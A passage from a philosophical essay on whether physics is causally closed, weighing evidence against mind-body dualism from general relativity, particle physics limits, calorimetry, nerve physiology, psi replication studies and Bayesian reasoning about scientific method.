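where g<sub>μν</sub> represents distances and durations. The divergence of g<sub>μν</sub> is also zero, which leaves

∂<sub>μ</sub>Ψ = 0.

So Ψ must have the same value everywhere and at all times. A human soul does not act on the Moon or in the time of the dinosaurs, so Ψ is zero in both cases. It must then be zero in the brain too, which means this soul does nothing.

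More complicated souls may escape this objection. Einstein's theory imposes four conditions of this kind, so an influence described by two, three or four independent numbers also fails. With about five, four might be used to meet the conditions, leaving one that the soul could set as it wants, though Pitts calls this way of counting crude. He suggests that a soul that evolved without guidance would be unlikely to have so many components, whereas God could have supplied them, so the objection bears mainly on atheists who believe in souls. But he admits that it is hard to say anything sensible about how many components an evolved soul would have.

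The traditional objection assumes from the start that nothing outside physics varies with time. This argument instead assumes that Einstein's equations, with an extra term, still hold where souls act, an assumption dualists could also question.

### The physics of everyday life

The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists already know all the laws of particles and forces that underlie everyday life. These laws make up the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. He does not claim that physics is nearly finished, or that knowing about particles helps much with psychology.

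The argument relies on quantum field theory, in which every particle is a vibration of a field that fills space. A modern field theory comes with an energy limit, or cutoff, below which it should be accurate. Newton's law of gravity includes no such limit, so physicists had to find out where it fails by testing it. Physicists don't need to know what happens above a field theory's cutoff, because unknown processes there affect low-energy events only through correction terms, which shrink as the energy falls further below the cutoff.

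Physicists have tested the Core Theory up to about 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts per particle, mainly at accelerators. (An electronvolt is a tiny unit of energy. Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 of them.) Even reactions inside the Sun stay below 10<sup>9</sup> electronvolts. Chemical reactions, including those in the brain, typically involve only a few, about ten billion times less than the tested limit.

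Known physics could still be incomplete at low energies if there were an undiscovered particle or force. If an unknown particle acted on the electrons in a brain, a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry implies that collisions between electrons and their antiparticles must sometimes produce it. Experimenters at the Large Electron-Positron Collider near Geneva looked for such particles indirectly by measuring how quickly a heavy particle called the Z boson decays, since each additional kind of light particle it could decay into would make it decay faster. They expressed the result as a number of kinds of neutrino and got 2.9840 ± 0.0082. Three kinds are known.

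This rules out any unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> electronvolts that interacts with matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of all those that pass through a person's body in a lifetime, about one collides with an atom there. Heavier particles could have escaped detection, but astronomers' estimates of dark matter limit how many there can be. At a mass of 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts, there can be at most about three per litre of space.

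A new force might be too weak for accelerators to reveal and yet add up over many particles, as gravity does. Experimenters have searched for such a "fifth force" by measuring the attraction between small objects made of different materials. Carroll summarises the results roughly as follows:

| Range of the force | Strongest force that experiments allow |
|---|---|
| A millimetre or more | A thousandth of the strength of gravity |
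| A tenth of a millimetre | About the strength of gravity |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 10<sup>9</sup> times gravity, or 10<sup>−27</sup> of electromagnetism |
| The width of an atom | 10<sup>−6</sup> of electromagnetism |

Most human cells are between a hundredth and a tenth of a millimetre across. Gravity between objects this small is negligible, so a force of similar strength could not make a nerve cell fire. At the scale of atoms, a force that contributed one millionth of the electrical energy that binds a hydrogen atom would be overwhelmed by random heat motion, whose energy at body temperature is about two thousand times greater.

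Ruling out new physical forces makes closure easier to test, even though closure would still hold if one were discovered. If Carroll is right, nobody could attribute an anomalous bodily movement to an undiscovered force, as Pauli attributed missing energy to an undiscovered particle, so the movement would be strong evidence against closure.

The collider and fifth-force limits apply to things that behave the same way everywhere, and a soul need not. Carroll acknowledges that his argument presumes a physical world, and that if this is wrong then "all bets are off". Pitts makes the corresponding objection to Carroll's earlier popular writing. He agrees that physical particles carrying psychic powers would have been found by now. But a new term in the equations could be zero in every accelerator and nonzero in a living brain. So the argument cannot establish that brains obey the Core Theory,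 because it assumes they do.

Carroll grants that an airtight proof is impossible, but he thinks sceptics have to say exactly how the equations should change. This seems a fair demand. Pitts shows that trying to meet it is not absurd, since physicists already have methods for calculating how quantum fields behave under an outside influence that varies from place to place. But neither he nor Cucu offers equations for when a soul acts and how strongly. Dualists have yet to produce a prediction as definite as "electrons behave in brains as they do elsewhere".

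Carroll also mentions a loophole that does not require anything non-physical. In his theory, the force an object exerts is the sum of the forces from its particles. One could instead imagine a force that depends on the whole arrangement, so that the particles of a human brain produce it but the same particles arranged as a cantaloupe do not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little motivation for it.

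Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, is more sympathetic to the idea that large things do not depend wholly on small ones. She suggests that the mathematics linking large and small scales in quantum field theory is fairly symmetrical, which leaves a technical possibility that large-scale facts do not supervene on small-scale ones. If so, physicists could have the right equations for particles and still be wrong to treat particles as the foundation of everything else, but that alone would not make anything non-physical.

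### Quantum chance

Closure is compatible with quantum chance, because it requires only that physical events fix the chances of later physical events. If physical causes don't determine an event, it doesn't follow that the event has a non-physical cause.

A dualist might still hope that the mind chooses among the outcomes that physics leaves open. The physicist Friedrich Beck and the neuroscientist John Eccles proposed in 1992 that quantum uncertainty allows a mind to affect the brain without spending energy. Let S be the complete physical state of a brain just before some quantum event, M a decision, and *o* one of the possible outcomes. Closure requires that

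P(*o* | S and M) = P(*o* | S),

so that once we know the physical state, learning about the decision does not change the probability of the outcome.

Suppose that the physical state gives a molecule in a nerve cell a 50 percent chance of changing shape, and that the change would help to raise the woman's arm. If her non-physical decision increases that chance, closure is false, even if no energy appears or disappears. If the chance stays at 50 percent, the decision has no influence on the outcome. A mind therefore can't use quantum chance to move the body without altering the probabilities that physicists calculate.

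A non-physical cause might hide its effect on a molecule by offsetting it in other cases, so that the molecule still changed shape half the time overall. The probability given by physics would then be right on average but wrong for each kind of decision. An experimenter could discover this only by sorting the events by what the person had decided.

Carroll counts quantum measurement among the possible exceptions to his argument. Physicists normally treat measurement outcomes as random apart from their probabilities, but some writers, including Roger Penrose, have explored the idea that the process has a hidden structure connected with consciousness. Cucu and Pitts think that quantum mechanics helps dualists, if it makes any difference, and that dualists would need it if energy turned out to be exactly conserved in brains. So quantum mechanics leaves room for an outside influence, but this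 isn't evidence that one exists.

### Physics without causes

Closure is a claim about causes, and many philosophers doubt that fundamental physics contains any. Their doubt may undermine the arguments so far, which rely on the idea that the laws of physics could support or contradict closure. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1913 that the law of causality was "a relic of a bygone age" that survived, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly supposed it to be harmless.

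*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* gives two main reasons for the view. Causes normally come before their effects, but the basic equations work equally well in both directions of time. And a cause is usually a particular event, such as striking a match, whereas the equations connect the state of a whole region of space with later events. To calculate what happens at a point one second from now, a physicist needs to know about everything within the distance light travels in a second. The equations don't single out the striking of the match as the cause and treat the rest as background. In these terms, Lee Harvey Oswald's shot is no more a cause of Kennedy's death than the publication of an essay by Quine in 1951.

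Few philosophers now follow Russell in giving up causes altogether. Most who accept his point about physics think causation is real but depends on more basic facts, as temperature does. The philosopher John Norton, whom Dimitrijević cites, compares causation to caloric, a notion we can keep for convenience.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, apply the point to closure. Newton's law *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration, and can be read in either direction. We think of the force as the cause because we can change the acceleration by changing the force, but generally not the other way round. Similarly, warming a room changes the reading on a thermometer, but altering the reading does not warm the room. Theorists of causation mark this difference by writing *a* := *f*/*m*, where := means that the right-hand side sets the left-hand side. The equations of physics don't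 mark it, so Ohmura and Kuniyoshi conclude that closure is undefined in the language of physics. They do not claim that physicists deny causation.

They accuse Kim of confusing closure with physical determinism, the claim that earlier physical states and the laws fix every later physical state. In their model, a higher, "mental" level corrects the states of a lower, physical level through feedback, somewhat as a thermostat's setting controls a heater. The physical level is not causally closed when the model is described in terms of what sets what, even though every physical state still follows from earlier ones when the model is described by ordinary equations.

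Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's view shows that someone can deny closure without thinking that any particle departs from the laws of physics. It does not help dualists, because both levels consist of the same physical things, and Ohmura and Kuniyoshi present it as a form of materialism.

*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* raises a different problem, about the evidence for closure. Melnyk's inductive case for closure needs known examples of sufficient physical causes, and fundamental physics cannot supply them if it has no causes. Physicalists may be able to find examples in less basic parts of physics, such as the study of heat, as Papineau has tried to do. Ney instead takes the value of the causal argument as a reason to think that fundamental physics does have causes. That is hard to accept if the causal argument was supposed to rest on physics.

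Physicalists could instead replace closure with a claim that does not mention causes:

The physical state of the world at one time, together with the laws of physics, fixes every later physical state or its probability.

This is determinism with an allowance for chance, and physicists' equations are at least the kind of thing that could support it. To use it in an argument for physicalism, we would also have to rewrite the interaction premise to say that bodies would sometimes move differently if people's decisions were different. Menzies's difficulty about difference-making would then return, because a decision can make a difference even when the physical state fixes everything that happens.

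The new claim has the advantage of plainly conflicting with Descartes's kind of dualism. If souls move bodies as he thought, then at some moment particles in a living brain do something that the equations, applied to the particles' earlier state, either rule out or predict with the wrong probability.

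## What have experiments on bodies and brains shown?

If souls push particles in living brains, physiologists should in principle be able to detect the push. They have studied muscles, nerves and whole animals for nearly two centuries and have not found a bodily movement that required such a push. How much this counts against souls depends on whether their methods would have detected it.

Suppose a special force acts in the body, and let *d* be the probability that experiments to date would have detected it. If the experiments never give false alarms, finding nothing changes the odds that the force exists as follows:

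new odds = old odds × (1 − *d*).

Finding nothing cuts the odds to a hundredth of what they were if *d* is 0.99, but hardly changes them if *d* is 0.01. So we need to know roughly how large *d* is for each kind of experiment.

### Why scientists believed in vital and mental forces

Some philosophers regard physicalism as a fashion. Papineau (2009) replies in *Physicalism and the Human Sciences* that a century earlier most educated people, including most working scientists, accepted that non-physical processes occur in living bodies and minds. Newtonian mechanics did not rule this out, because its laws describe how matter responds to forces but leave open which forces there are. Papineau explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the mechanical philosophers of the early seventeenth century had thought that matter moves only when other matter strikes it. Newton's followers dropped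 that rule and were free to add magnetic, chemical, vital and mental forces to gravity.

From the middle of the nineteenth century, the conservation of energy restricted theories of vital and mental forces. Such forces had to follow strict laws, because a force that arose spontaneously might create energy. Many physiologists accepted this and continued to believe in the forces. The phrase "nervous energy" originally meant the potential energy of a nervous force field. The English physiologist William Benjamin Carpenter thought that vital force could turn into heat or electricity and back again.

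Helmholtz, who argued from the conservation of energy against a life force, had studied under a vitalist, Johannes Müller. Müller believed that an organizing force directed the chemistry of the body, and doubted that anyone would ever measure the speed of a nerve signal. In 1850 Helmholtz measured it in a frog by stimulating the nerve at two distances from the muscle and comparing how long the muscle took to twitch. The signal travelled at roughly 30 metres per second, about a tenth of the speed of sound. The measurement did not refute vital forces, and the physiologist Ewald Hering went on defending them. According to Patton, in *Organic Memory and the Perils of Perigenesis*, Hering explained perception by an "organic memory" supported by vital forces throughout the body.

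In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch shook apart the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each cell grew into a complete, smaller larva. Driesch argued that no machine could be cut in half and leave two whole machines. He took the result as evidence that a non-physical agency, which he called "entelechy", guides development. He defended this view well into the twentieth century, and suggested that entelechy need not add energy, since it could work by holding back processes that would otherwise occur.

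Even scientists with no interest in vital forces could not say how nerves worked. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, wrote in a textbook reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology that electrical and chemical changes accompany nerve activity, "the meaning of which is still obscure". He set aside the question of what nervous forces were.

Scientists gave up special chemical forces first, after physicists began in 1927 to use quantum mechanics to explain the bonds between atoms as the effect of ordinary electrical attraction. Vital and mental forces lost their scientific support a little later. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau dates this change to the middle of the twentieth century, when a detailed understanding of the electrochemistry of nerve cells convinced most scientists that there are no special mental forces. In *Thinking about Consciousness*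 (2002), he also mentions the discovery of DNA, which bears on Driesch's puzzle because each of the two cells carries a full copy of the hereditary instructions. Philosophers began to publish the modern arguments for physicalism in the 1950s, and Papineau thinks all of them relied on causal closure in some form.

The timing supports Papineau's claim that evidence, and not just taste, moved people towards physicalism. But a blog post, *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, calls his history quick and in places speculative, and asks whether more detailed work by historians supports it. A reader who had been studying vitalism replied that Papineau is right about the importance of energy conservation. Papineau exaggerates when he writes that anyone who believes in non-physical processes is now "regarded as a crank", since about a quarter of the philosophers in the 2013 survey he cites elsewhere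 leaned towards non-physicalism about the mind.

Buhler objects that Democritus and Lucretius held much the same view as modern physicalists without any modern physiology. That is true, but people can be right before they have good evidence, and Papineau's claim is about when the evidence arrived. Buhler also thinks that refuting the forces proposed by eighteenth-century researchers, such as the Scottish physician Robert Whytt, does nothing to refute souls, because those forces were only "quasi-physical". This objection is weaker, because a soul that moves the body has to make some difference to a nerve or a muscle, and experimenters can look for unexplained differences there without knowing what kind of thing produces them.

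### Dogs and people in calorimeters

In 1894 the German physiologist Max Rubner published a test of whether living things get all their energy from food. He measured the heat that dogs gave off in a chamber called a calorimeter, and calculated how much energy their bodies had released from the food and body tissue they had used up and the waste they produced. If a vital force had also supplied energy, the dogs would have given off more heat than he calculated.

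Rubner's experiments covered 45 days, with dogs that were fasting or eating meat, fat or both. The calculated total was 17,406 kilocalories and the measured total was 17,350, a difference of about 0.3 percent. The totals agreed less closely in shorter runs, and differed by about 3 percent in one two-day fast.

Around 1900, Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict did the same with people at Wesleyan University. A volunteer lived for several days in a sealed chamber about two metres long. Water running through pipes carried away the heat, and the experimenters measured how much the water warmed up. They also analysed the food, the waste and the air. In some experiments the volunteer rode a stationary bicycle for hours a day. They checked the apparatus by burning a known amount of alcohol inside it. Over the whole series, the energy people took in matched the energy they gave off to within a fraction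 of one percent.

These experiments would easily have detected a vital force that did much of the body's work. If such a force, rather than food, had supplied 75 watts of pedalling for eight hours a day, the chamber would have gained about 500 unexplained kilocalories a day, more than a tenth of what a hard-working volunteer used. For a force of that size, *d* is close to 1.

Rubner, Atwater and Benedict supplied experimental evidence for energy conservation in whole living bodies. A century later, a dualist website's page, *Is the Physical Causally Closed?*, claimed that there is "little or no experimental evidence" for energy conservation inside living bodies and especially inside brains. The claim about brains is much harder to dismiss.

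### How small a push could hide

A resting adult uses about 2,300 kilocalories a day. Converted into joules per second, that is

2,300 × 4,184 J ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 111 watts.

Even if the human experiments were accurate to 0.1 percent, which is generous, they could have missed an unexplained energy supply of up to 0.11 watts. Raising a 4-kilogram arm so that its middle rises 30 centimetres takes about 12 joules. A soul that did all the work of raising an arm once every two minutes would need to supply 0.1 watts, which the chamber would have missed.

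A soul could do with far less, because the muscles have their own supply of energy and need only a signal. Nerve signals depend on ion channels, which are proteins that form tiny gates in the membrane of a nerve cell. When a typical voltage-controlled channel opens, about 12 elementary electric charges move across the membrane, where the voltage is at most about a tenth of a volt. The energy involved is therefore roughly

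12 × (1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> coulombs) × 0.1 volts ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules.

Dividing the undetected power by this energy gives

0.11 watts ÷ (2 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules) ≈ 5.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> channels per second.

Atwater and Benedict's results are consistent with a soul opening more than six million channels per second in each of the human brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells. A cell that is already close to firing may fire if only a few more open.

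Better calorimeters would not solve the problem. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so detecting one extra channel opening per second would require measuring the brain's heat to one part in 10<sup>20</sup>. No calorimeter could detect a mental force that conserved energy, or a mind that only changed which of several events occurred when all of them required the same energy. For such influences, *d* is practically zero. Calorimetry therefore gives strong evidence against a vital force that powers the body, but almost none against a mind that directs it without supplying energy.

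### The nerve impulse

To look for a steering mind, physiologists would have to study the nerve cells themselves. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, at Cambridge, published an account of the impulse in the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick and wide enough for them to push an electrode inside. They used a feedback circuit to hold the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value and measured the current that flowed. When they replaced most of the sodium in the surrounding seawater, part of the current disappeared, so they could separate the sodium current from the potassium current.

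They found equations that fitted these measurements. In simplified notation, the voltage *V* across a patch of membrane obeys

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*<sub>Na</sub>*m*<sup>3</sup>*h*(*V* − *E*<sub>Na</sub>) − *g*<sub>K</sub>*n*<sup>4</sup>(*V* − *E*<sub>K</sub>) − *g*<sub>L</sub>(*V* − *E*<sub>L</sub>).

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is any current the experimenter supplies. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small general leak. Each *g* is a maximum conductance, and each *E* is the voltage at which the corresponding current would stop. *m*, *h* and *n* vary between 0 and 1 and describe how far the pathways for sodium and potassium are open. They depend only on the voltage and its recent history.

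Hodgkin and Huxley based their equations on experiments that held the voltage fixed, so predicting the impulse, in which the voltage changes rapidly, was a fair test. The impulse Huxley calculated had about the right height and shape, and its speed was 18.8 metres per second, compared with the 21.2 they had measured. An 11 percent error is not negligible, but axons differ from one another, and the constants in the equations were averages from several. The equations had no term for a nervous force, and none seemed necessary to explain the impulse.

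Dualists can fairly object that the axon was in a dish, so if a squid has a mind, it was no longer using that nerve. The same objection applies to later work on mammals. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into single cells in slices of rat brain. A cell fired at nearly the same moments each time, to within about a millisecond. Little besides the input affected when the cell fired, but the slice of brain wasn't making a decision.

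In *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics*, the philosopher David Yates describes a kind of property that such tests would miss by design. An emergent property, in his sense, appears only when matter reaches a certain complexity, and it gives the whole powers that its parts lack. If mass were emergent, adding up the masses of an object's parts would give the wrong total. To find an emergent mental power, we would have to compare the behaviour of a whole working brain, or at least a large part of one, with a prediction based on its cells. Nobody has done this for a human decision. A single nerve cell can receive signals from thousands of others, and experimenters can record only a small fraction of them, so when a cell in an awake brain fires unexpectedly, they normally attribute it to an input they did not record. They are probably right, but they would give the same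 explanation if a soul had caused the cell to fire.

The physiology of nerve cells is still some evidence for physicalism, because it shows that the parts of the brain work by processes that also occur outside it. A dualist has to suppose that these processes, though regular in every preparation tested, go slightly differently when a mind is present. That is possible, but physiologists have found nothing to suggest it. In *Volition and Physical Laws*, Burns (1999) considers how a free choice might change the physical world, but she concedes that no physics experiment has established that volition exists.

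Not everyone who knew the evidence well became a physicalist. John Eccles shared the 1963 Nobel Prize with Hodgkin and Huxley. In 1951 he and his colleagues had recorded from inside nerve cells in the spinal cords of anaesthetised cats, and the results persuaded him that signals pass between those cells chemically, not electrically as he had argued. He remained a dualist all his life and spent his later years looking for a place where the mind might act.

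Eccles proposed early on that the mind might act on the brain at the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. One cell signals to the next by releasing vesicles, which are packets of a chemical, and Eccles suggested that the mind could trigger a signal by slightly shifting a vesicle. He hoped that quantum uncertainty would account for the energy needed. In a 1999 paper, the biologist David L. Wilson showed that moving a vesicle takes more energy, for longer, than quantum uncertainty allows.

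We can see the difficulty by using the ion channel again. On a popular but loose reading of the uncertainty principle, a process can "borrow" an energy *E* only for a time of about *ħ*/2*E*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a channel this is

(5.3 × 10<sup>−35</sup> joule-seconds) ÷ (2 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> seconds.

A protein the size of a channel takes about a microsecond or more to change shape, which is billions of times too long for quantum uncertainty to account for the energy needed. A mind that opened channels would therefore have to violate conservation of energy. Eccles later proposed with Beck that the mind alters the probabilities of quantum events, but this would also depart from physics.

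Some dualists accept this. In *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws*, Mohrhoff argues that a mind that acts on the brain must cause departures from the laws of physics, and that quantum chance doesn't avoid this. He suggests that the conscious self modifies the electromagnetic interactions between particles. His position is more honest than Eccles's and easier to test, although Atwater and Benedict's figures show how much tests would have to improve.

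### Testing for extrasensory perception

Driesch, who believed in non-physical causes, became president of the Society for Psychical Research in 1926. It was a reasonable place to look for evidence of them. If minds can influence matter or gain information without the senses, researchers can test for this by asking people to guess and counting the correct answers, instead of searching for a tiny effect among billions of nerve cells.

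In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. In the first, participants saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct side at random *after* the guess, so participants should have been right half the time on average. When the hidden picture was erotic, they were right in 828 of 1,560 trials, or 53.1 percent, which is 48 more than half.

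Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, report a much larger repetition called the Transparent Psi Project, where "psi" means telepathy, precognition and similar abilities. Before it began, a panel of 29 experts agreed on the method. Fifteen of them thought Bem's results showed extrasensory perception, fourteen did not, and Bem himself took part. The team published its analysis plan in advance, and its software sent the data to a public website as they came in.

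Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people, who made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures. They were right 49.89 percent of the time, which was about 40 correct guesses fewer than half. At Bem's rate, they would have made about 1,160 more than half. Chance typically shifts a total of this size by about 100, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Bem's. Kekecs and colleagues calculated that their result was 72 times more likely if people were guessing at random than if they had some ability to do better.

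They also checked whether a few gifted people might have balanced out a few who were reliably wrong. If so, people who did well on odd-numbered trials should also have done well on even-numbered ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.026, close to zero.

An auditor, James Kennedy, later found several departures from the plan, and Kekecs and colleagues published a correction in the same year. For example, the team had promised to keep a continuous outside record of changes to the software but recorded only its starting state. One auditor of the computer systems also had ties to a participating laboratory. These lapses would have cast doubt on a positive result, because someone might have tampered with the software to produce one, but they are unlikely to explain a result at chance.

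The project could have missed a very small effect. It had a more than 95 percent chance of detecting a true success rate of 51 percent, but if the true rate were 50.2 percent or lower, it would have wrongly supported pure chance more than half the time. Kekecs and colleagues say they cannot rule out extrasensory perception and did not set out to. They conclude that Bem's finding was probably an artefact and that his method is unlikely to provide evidence of such an ability even if it exists.

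Other experiments test more directly whether minds move matter by having a person try to influence a machine that produces random numbers. In 2006, Holger Bösch, Fiona Steinkamp and Emil Boller combined 380 such studies and found a tiny average effect in the intended direction. Smaller studies tended to show larger effects, which is what we would expect if researchers tended to publish small studies only when they succeeded.

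Rabeyron (2020), in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, argues that psi results lead to a paradox that calls into question whether the scientific method suits psi research. If an effect fades whenever experimenters take precautions against error, error is the simpler explanation, though he may be right that psi would be strange enough to frustrate ordinary experiments.

A positive result would not have refuted physicalism at once. Physicists might have looked for a new physical signal, as they looked for the neutrino. *Is physicalism "really" true?*, a dissertation, argues that physicalism has already been refuted because well-attested evidence violates causal closure. It concedes that a physicalist can always wait for a future physics to accommodate the evidence, but treats this as a sign of weakness. That criticism seems fair if the wait has no limit. The Transparent Psi Project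 makes the question less pressing, since it casts doubt on one of the stronger pieces of evidence of this kind.

### Can physics rule out the data in advance?

In 2018, the psychologist Etzel Cardeña reviewed the experimental evidence for psi in *American Psychologist* and concluded that it is comparable in quality and strength to the evidence for many accepted findings in psychology. Arthur Reber and James Alcock replied in the same journal that psi cannot exist, whatever the experiments seem to show, because it would violate basic principles of science. They argued that precognition would reverse cause and effect and the direction of time, telepathy would conflict with the fact that signals weaken with distance, and psychokinesis would break the laws of thermodynamics. They compared reports of psi to a report of a flying pig, to which the sensible response is to look for the mistake.

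Cardeña replied in a paper whose title quotes Reber and Alcock's phrase "The data are irrelevant". He complained that they had not examined the experiments and that their physics was out of date. He has a point about the physics, at least where time is concerned, because the basic equations work equally well in both directions of time. But Reber and Alcock would have a better argument in the physics of known particles and forces, which leaves little room for an unknown signal strong enough to affect a brain.

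Suppose somebody puts the odds in favour of precognition at one to a million, and an experiment then gives a result that is a hundred times more likely if precognition is real than if it isn't. The odds rise to one to ten thousand. This person has taken the data fully into account and still has good reason to doubt precognition. Reber and Alcock go further and treat the odds as exactly zero, so no result could raise them.

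If no experiment could have counted in favour of psi, none can count against it, and the 37,836 guesses are not evidence either way. Physicalists who want to use the failure of psi experiments as evidence for closure have to admit that success would have been evidence against it. On those terms, Cardeña's side has done badly. A 2016 analysis of the kinds of experiment Bem had used found the largest effect in the kind that rewards correct guesses, as the curtain test does. It drew on 14 such studies with 863 participants, and the project that failed to repeat the effect had over twice that number of participants.

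## Does the success of science support physicalism or presuppose it?

Physicalists draw only a small part of their evidence from experiments on nerves and extrasensory perception. Over the past four centuries, scientists have found physical causes for lightning, tides, infections and heredity, and no result has forced them to accept a nonphysical cause. Many physicalists infer that events not yet explained also have physical causes.

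In Andrew Melnyk's 2003 version of this argument, which Buhler quotes, physicists have found sufficient physical causes for very many kinds of physical effect, and no effect for which a non-physical cause is necessary or even likely to become necessary. Melnyk concludes that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, including those nobody has examined and those scientists have examined but cannot yet explain. This is an enumerative induction, like the one from tested samples of copper to all copper. He uses another in *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind* (2007), on the Internet Infidels website, where he defends the view that the mind is physical in much the same way as the digestive or immune system. In *From Materialism to Physicalism*, he compares physicalism to the hypothesis that every chemical atom is a system of physical particles. He thinks both are empirical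 hypotheses, but physicalism covers everything.

David Papineau's version assumes less. Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer objected in 2001 that he had to assume that physiological conditions and laws determine people's bodily movements. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, grant that current physiologists cannot account for all bodily movements, but deny that the argument depends on this. It depends only on the claim that long and detailed research should have revealed any special causal powers that minds had, and has not.

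Melnyk generalises from successes, so he needs solved cases that resemble the unsolved ones, whereas Papineau generalises from failed searches and needs searches that could have succeeded. Montero and Papineau acknowledge that if you have only gone into your cellar by day, never having seen bats there gives you little reason to think there are none. They reply that no other kind of investigation has found special mental causes either. They add that introspection may show that our thoughts cause our actions, but this does not show that these thoughts are something over and above the physical. Their reply helps only if at least some of the other investigations could have found such causes.

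### Solved and unsolved mysteries

Buhler sorts physical effects into three groups. Set A contains effects with a known and undisputed physical cause. Set B, which is part of A, contains former mysteries that turned out to have physical causes, such as diseases that doctors now trace to viruses. Set C contains the remaining mysteries, and Buhler's examples include miracle healings and cancer. Physicalists infer from B that the effects in C have physical causes too. But this inference is reliable only if B is representative of C, and Buhler thinks physicalists cannot assume that it is without begging the question.

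His description of the sample makes the argument look worse than it is. Every member of set B has a physical cause by definition, so it is no discovery that they all do. A physicalist should start instead from every former mystery that scientists have settled, whatever the answer was, because it is then a real finding that all the answers were physical.

That larger sample could still be unrepresentative. A dualist who thinks that only minds are non-physical expects tides and infections to have physical causes, so successful explanations of them are no evidence against this kind of dualism. The cases that matter to the dispute involve thought and deliberate action, and scientists have settled far fewer of them.

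Buhler also thinks one could argue in the opposite direction, from the many mysteries still in set C to the conclusion that some physical effects will never turn out to have physical causes. He admits this would be hasty, but says it is no hastier than the physicalist's inference. This seems wrong. Research takes time, so physicalists and dualists both expect unsolved problems at any given date, and their existence favours neither side. Meanwhile, many problems have moved from C to B, and none has been shown to involve a non-physical cause.

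Buhler's more serious objection is that nobody was trying to add to such a list. A mechanic can fix a car without finding out which Toyota factory built it, and an astrophysicist can study galaxies without finding out whether a god made them. If researchers attend only to physical causes, we should expect them to report only physical causes.

The history of physiology is a partial answer to him. Driesch and Eccles looked for non-physical influences on living bodies and hoped to find them. Researchers who look only for physical causes can still notice when those causes don't fully explain a result. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations had no term for a mental force, but if one had acted on their squid axons, the impulse they calculated might well have differed from the one they measured.

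### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis, shows how much depends on the way researchers search. Suppose they have investigated 50 puzzling processes in the body and have reported no non-physical cause. Call this record *E*, and compare two hypotheses:

- *K*: none of these processes has a non-physical cause.
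- *R*: each process has a 10 percent chance of having one.

Let *s* be the probability that the researchers would recognise and report a non-physical cause if they met one. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule then says

P(*K* | *E*) / P(*R* | *E*) = [P(*K*) / P(*R*)] × [P(*E* | *K*) / P(*E* | *R*)].

In words, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more probable the record is on one hypothesis than on the other. If *K* is true and the researchers make no false reports, the record is certain, so P(*E* | *K*) = 1. If *R* is true, each investigation has a probability of 0.1 × *s* of ending in a report of a non-physical cause. The probability of 50 investigations without such a report is therefore

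P(*E* | *R*) = (1 − 0.1*s*)<sup>50</sup>.

The table gives the results for someone who starts out undecided and for someone who starts out doubting *K*.

| Would researchers recognise a non-physical cause? | *s* | P(*E* given *R*) | New probability of *K*, starting from 50% | New probability of *K*, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | 0.9 | 0.009 | 99% | 93% |
| Sometimes | 0.3 | 0.22 | 82% | 34% |
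| Hardly ever | 0.01 | 0.95 | 51% | 10.5% |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |

The researchers have the same 50 successes in every row. In the top row these should persuade even the doubter, but in the bottom row they should persuade nobody. In 1939 the physicist Arthur Eddington described a man who studied sea life with a net whose holes were two inches wide and concluded that no sea creature is less than two inches long. More fishing with the same net would not have revealed his mistake.

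An open search is still not enough if it leaves out the cases on which the hypotheses differ. Suppose none of the 50 processes was a decision, and we replace *R* with the hypothesis that only decisions have non-physical causes. The record then has probability 1 on both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds unchanged even if *s* is 1.

### A rule or a habit

Some defenders of methodological naturalism think that *s* must be zero for supernatural causes, because scientific methods do not let scientists consider them. The United States National Academy of Sciences took this view in a 1998 booklet on teaching evolution. Judge John E. Jones relied on a similar view in 2005, when he ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* that intelligent design, the claim that a designer must have produced some features of living things, is not science. Ruse (2005), in *Methodological Naturalism Under Attack*, calls methodological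 naturalism an assumption or working hypothesis that people can understand nature, including human thought, through unguided laws.

Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman, in *How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism*, call this rule intrinsic methodological naturalism and distinguish it from a provisory kind. On the provisory reading, scientists look for natural causes because natural explanations have kept succeeding and supernatural ones have kept failing, and strong enough evidence could change their minds. Similarly, the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced in 1775 that it would no longer consider proposals for perpetual motion machines. Its members had seen many of them fail and did not want to waste more time, but a working machine would still have proved them wrong.

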